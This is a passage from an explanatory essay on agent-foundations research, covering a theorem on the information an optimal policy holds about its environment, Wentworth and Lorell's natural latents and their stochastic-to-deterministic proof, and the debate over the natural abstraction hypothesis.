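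Suppose there are n states and m actions. A policy assigns one action to each state, so there are mⁿ policies. An observer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities treats all possible environments as equally likely. Mapping each environment to its best policy is a coarse-graining, in which each cell contains the environments that share a best policy. (Environments in which two policies tie for best take up no volume.) The cells all have the same volume, because swapping the effects of actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possibilities to 1/mⁿ of the original volume, which gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information. The figure is the same whether the agent maximises its total reward over a fixed period, its long-run average reward or a sum that discounts later rewards.

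With ten states and four actions, the policy carries 20 bits about an environment with 360 independent transition probabilities, so the implied world model is very partial. Twenty bits is also exactly the space needed to store the policy as a table with ten rows, each naming one of four actions. Under the theorem, then, a plain look-up table contains information about the world. Harwood and colleagues measure only how much information the policy contains, and make no claim about the form a world model must take.

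The agent in this theorem acts on its environment, as Faustino had wanted the IMP's controller to do. He also asked for a result about approximate success, which is still missing because the theorem covers only policies that are exactly optimal, have no memory and see the full state. Harwood and colleagues leave open whether a policy that comes within δ of the best performance must also carry some minimum amount of information about its environment.

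## Natural latents and abstraction: what is on record and how the ideas compare

Faustino has no known post on natural latents, Wentworth's theory of concepts that different minds can share. Dovetail's publication list, *Our Writings*, includes his posts on the IMP but none by him on natural latents. He may have joined the fellows' reading of Wentworth's posts, but Altair's account doesn't list the participants.

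The IMP gives no reason to prefer one coarse description of the world to another, so even the odd-even controller counts as a faithful model. The theory of natural latents offers a possible reason, which is that some descriptions translate reliably from one mind to another.

### Concepts that translate

Two models can make identical predictions and still use quite different internal variables, a problem the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when translation between such models is guaranteed. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a latent, a variable it does not observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. For example, a coin's bias is a latent because we see only the flips.

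Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

The first quantity is the information, in bits, that the two parts still share once Λ is known. The second is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X₁ alone. A natural latent therefore accounts for everything the two parts have in common, and can be worked out from either part. In practice these quantities are small rather than zero, and the theorems allow for that.

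Suppose a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Flips are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy depends on how many flips each part contains. After one head, the chance that the bias is 0.8 is 80%, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty out of the original 1 bit. But if X₁ and X₂ are batches of 100 flips, each batch leaves less than a ten-billionth of a bit on average, so the bias is very nearly a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell likewise recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a biased die as two batches of 500, because their error bound grows with the number of parts.

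If Alice's latent Λ is natural, it is a function of Bob's latent, as long as Bob's latent also mediates between X₁ and X₂. The proof for the exact case uses redundancy, which means that one can calculate Λ from either X₁ or X₂ and always get the same answer. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the answers calculated from them must be independent too. Answers that always agree can be independent only if they never vary, so each value of Bob's latent goes with a single value of Λ.

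Bob might describe the coin by how the metal is distributed inside it and never think about probabilities. If his description explains everything the two batches have in common, Alice can be sure that her "0.2 or 0.8" is computable from it. His description may not be computable from hers, because it may contain details that hers lacks. If both latents are natural, each is a relabelling of the other.

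Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

The guarantee holds only if the agents already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts. Many pairs of parts have no natural latent.

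### The withdrawn proof and its replacement

The redundancy condition above is the deterministic version. The stochastic version is weaker, and requires only that X₂ reveals nothing more about Λ to someone who knows X₁, and vice versa:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = 0 and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = 0

A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) illustrated the difference between stochastic and deterministic natural latents with a mirror that fogs and a person who gets goose pimples below the same temperature. Someone who sees the fog learns nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, but still doesn't know exactly how cold it is. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one. Whether the temperature is below the threshold is a deterministic natural latent, because either the mirror or the person's skin is enough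 to determine it.

Wentworth and Lorell had based an earlier version of their paper on the stochastic conditions, but these gave weaker guarantees of translation. They conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one that is nearly as good also exists. In *$500 Bounty Problem* (April 2025), they offered a reward for a proof. They announced their own proof that August but later withdrew it. In one step, they had replaced the latent with a new variable, drawn at random using only one of the two parts, and assumed that the errors would stay small. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) describes counterexamples in which the error from this step has no bound, along with numerical evidence for the conjecture itself.

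Harwood worked on the repair with Jeremy Gillen. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood points out that two deterministic latents are always available. One is a copy of X₁ or X₂. It mediates perfectly, and its only error is the uncertainty that remains about the copied variable once the other is known. The second is a constant, which is trivially redundant and has an error equal to the information that X₁ and X₂ share. For two single flips of the coin above, the constant's error is only 0.10 bits because the flips are nearly independent. In Harwood and Gillen's numerical tests, the best deterministic latent never seemed to have more than twice the total error of the best stochastic one.

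*Redux: (∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave a new proof of the conjecture on 11 August 2026, so it is now a theorem. A comment on the proof notes that if the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, with no slack, its redundancy errors can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor. Allowing any fixed amount of slack restores a bound.

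The theorem is useful in practice because stochastic latents are easier to find in data than deterministic ones. A researcher can look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. The theorem then guarantees that a deterministic latent also exists, and the translation result applies to it.

### Odd and even on a ring

A deterministic natural latent is a function of X₁, so it divides the states of X₁ into cells and is therefore a coarse-graining. This makes it comparable with the readings in Faustino's posts. Neither Faustino nor Wentworth and Lorell drew the comparison that follows.

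A walker starts on a random square of a ring of eight squares, numbered 0 to 7, and moves one square forward per step. X₁ is the walker's position now, and X₂ is its position one step later. The parity of X₁ (whether it is odd or even) meets Faustino's feedback condition, as it did for the walking robot. It is also redundant in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, because either position alone determines it. X₁ gives it directly, and X₂ always has the opposite parity, since each step moves the walker from odd to even or from even to odd.

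But the reading doesn't mediate between the two positions. Each position carries 3 bits, and because X₁ determines X₂, they share all 3. The reading accounts for only 1 bit and leaves 2 unexplained. Someone who knows only that the present square is even cannot tell whether the next is 1, 3, 5 or 7, while someone who knows that the present square is 6 can.

The feedback condition requires a reading to predict its own next value, whereas mediation requires it to contain all the information the present position gives about the next one. The only natural latent here is the walker's full position, up to relabelling. The same is true of any world with a deterministic update rule, because the next state is a function of the present state and so itself satisfies both of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions. Faustino's theorem gives the same description when observability is added. The two theories agree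 in this setting, but neither reduces the state to anything simpler.

The theories diverge when the walk is random. Suppose the walker moves forward or back with equal probability. Odd and even still alternate, but two successive positions now share only 2 bits, so the reading leaves 1 bit unexplained. If X₂ is instead the position ten steps later, the reading leaves just 0.0014 bits unexplained, because by then the walker is almost equally likely to be on any of the four squares with the right parity. Odd-or-even is then a natural latent to a close approximation. Wentworth and Lorell describe this pattern for Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. Over a long enough interval, some component of the state may persist while everything else gets scrambled, and that component is then a natural latent.

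The reading that seemed a poor model of Faustino's robot can therefore be the right summary of a walker, depending on which two moments one compares. The deterministic IMP cannot express this.

Natural latents, like the IMP's models, rest on correlation alone, so the hour is a natural latent between Harwood's clocks in Brighton and Aberystwyth. This reliance on correlation matters less for a theory of concepts than for a theory of control, because Alice and Bob only need to talk about the same hour, not change it.

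### The dispute over natural abstractions

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that many different minds will converge on the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. This is a bolder claim than the translation theorem, which guarantees that Alice's concept is translatable if it is a natural latent but doesn't show that she will use one. Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect that she will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between two parts, which suits a predictor with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that one can recover from either part, which suits a system that must work when some of its inputs are unreliable.

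Harwood argued against the hypothesis in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), written during the fellowship after a conversation with Altair and other fellows. He attributes convergence almost entirely to similarities between the minds. For example, an agent with a black-and-white camera would not form the concept "blue" from the scene in front of it, while an otherwise identical agent with a colour camera might.

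His main example is a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels, in which an agent moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. One agent scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. If its program has to be short, it will probably treat the grid as two halves. A second agent has the same sensors and limit on program length, but scores for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the inner square. It would divide the grid into a rim of 20 pixels and a centre of 16. An agent with no limit on program length could do without these concepts and follow a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels.

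Harwood concluded that two systems need similar sensors, surroundings, constraints and goals to form similar concepts. He warned that a hypothesis with all these conditions comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

One commenter on the post agreed only that the agents need similar surroundings. The commenter argued that their senses can differ, since humans cannot see infrared or radio waves but formed concepts of both as their abilities grew, and that their goals and constraints can differ too, provided that these reward general-purpose abilities and the agent actually acquires them. A capable agent could avoid natural abstractions by simulating the world in full detail, but it might need exponentially more computation or data. The commenter also predicted that natural abstractions form a discrete set, so weaker agents should use different selections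 from it rather than a continuum of concepts. Harwood wrote that this cleared up a lot. Another reader suggested putting both agents on the same board, where each would need to learn how the other divides the grid to predict its moves.

The definition of a natural latent helps explain why the pixel game doesn't refute the hypothesis. If the starting colours are independent, the pixels share no information, and a constant already satisfies both conditions. "Top half" is useful only because of the scoring rule. But the game shows that agents can have good reason to use concepts that are not natural latents. Defenders of the hypothesis can also dismiss any agent that fails to converge as not general enough, so the hypothesis will be hard to test until someone specifies how much generality it requires.

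Two suggestions in Harwood's post would make the claim more precise. Altair proposed that small changes in an agent's goals should change its concepts only slightly, and that a large change in concepts should require exponentially different goals. Harwood proposed a selection theorem that would show that any agent that succeeds at its goals must use a certain set of abstractions. He knew of no work on either idea.

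Robert Adragna studied the assumptions behind the hypothesis as a fellow in Dovetail's winter 2025–26 cohort. He asked how an abstraction can be universal and still depend on the observer's goals, whether a dataset can represent the world without bias, and what an empirical test would involve. He also asked whether the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that different neural networks come to represent the world in similar ways, counts as evidence.

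Adragna also asks about the number of natural latents. "Dog" may be a natural latent over a collection of dogs, but any group within it, such as the grey dogs with three legs, may have a narrower concept as its natural latent. Ten dogs form 1,013 groups of two or more. Even if each group has a natural latent, the translation theorem doesn't predict which of these latents a mind will learn.

Margot Stakenborg, another fellow in that cohort, gave a sceptical answer to the question about neural networks. According to the summary of her talk in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*, she attributes their convergence to shared human-scale training data and built-in biases. She argues that physics itself is a patchwork of theories for different scales, and that even reducing thermodynamics to statistical mechanics involves choices by the observer. This challenges one of Wentworth and Lorell's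 favourite examples, the temperature of a gas. They say that the temperature can be estimated from any moderately sized chunk of the gas, and that well-separated chunks are almost independent once the temperature is known. Both claims can be true once someone has chosen the chunks, so her objection applies mainly to that choice, which the translation theorem takes as given.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) offers a position between Wentworth's and Harwood's. It compares concepts to the similar body shapes of sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs, which evolved separately under similar pressures. On this view, convergence can be real and useful but may break down if an AI system's architecture or training changes. These conditions are close to the ones Harwood listed, but the analogy shows why they need not make the claim trivial, since sharks and dolphins have similar shapes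 despite being far from identical.
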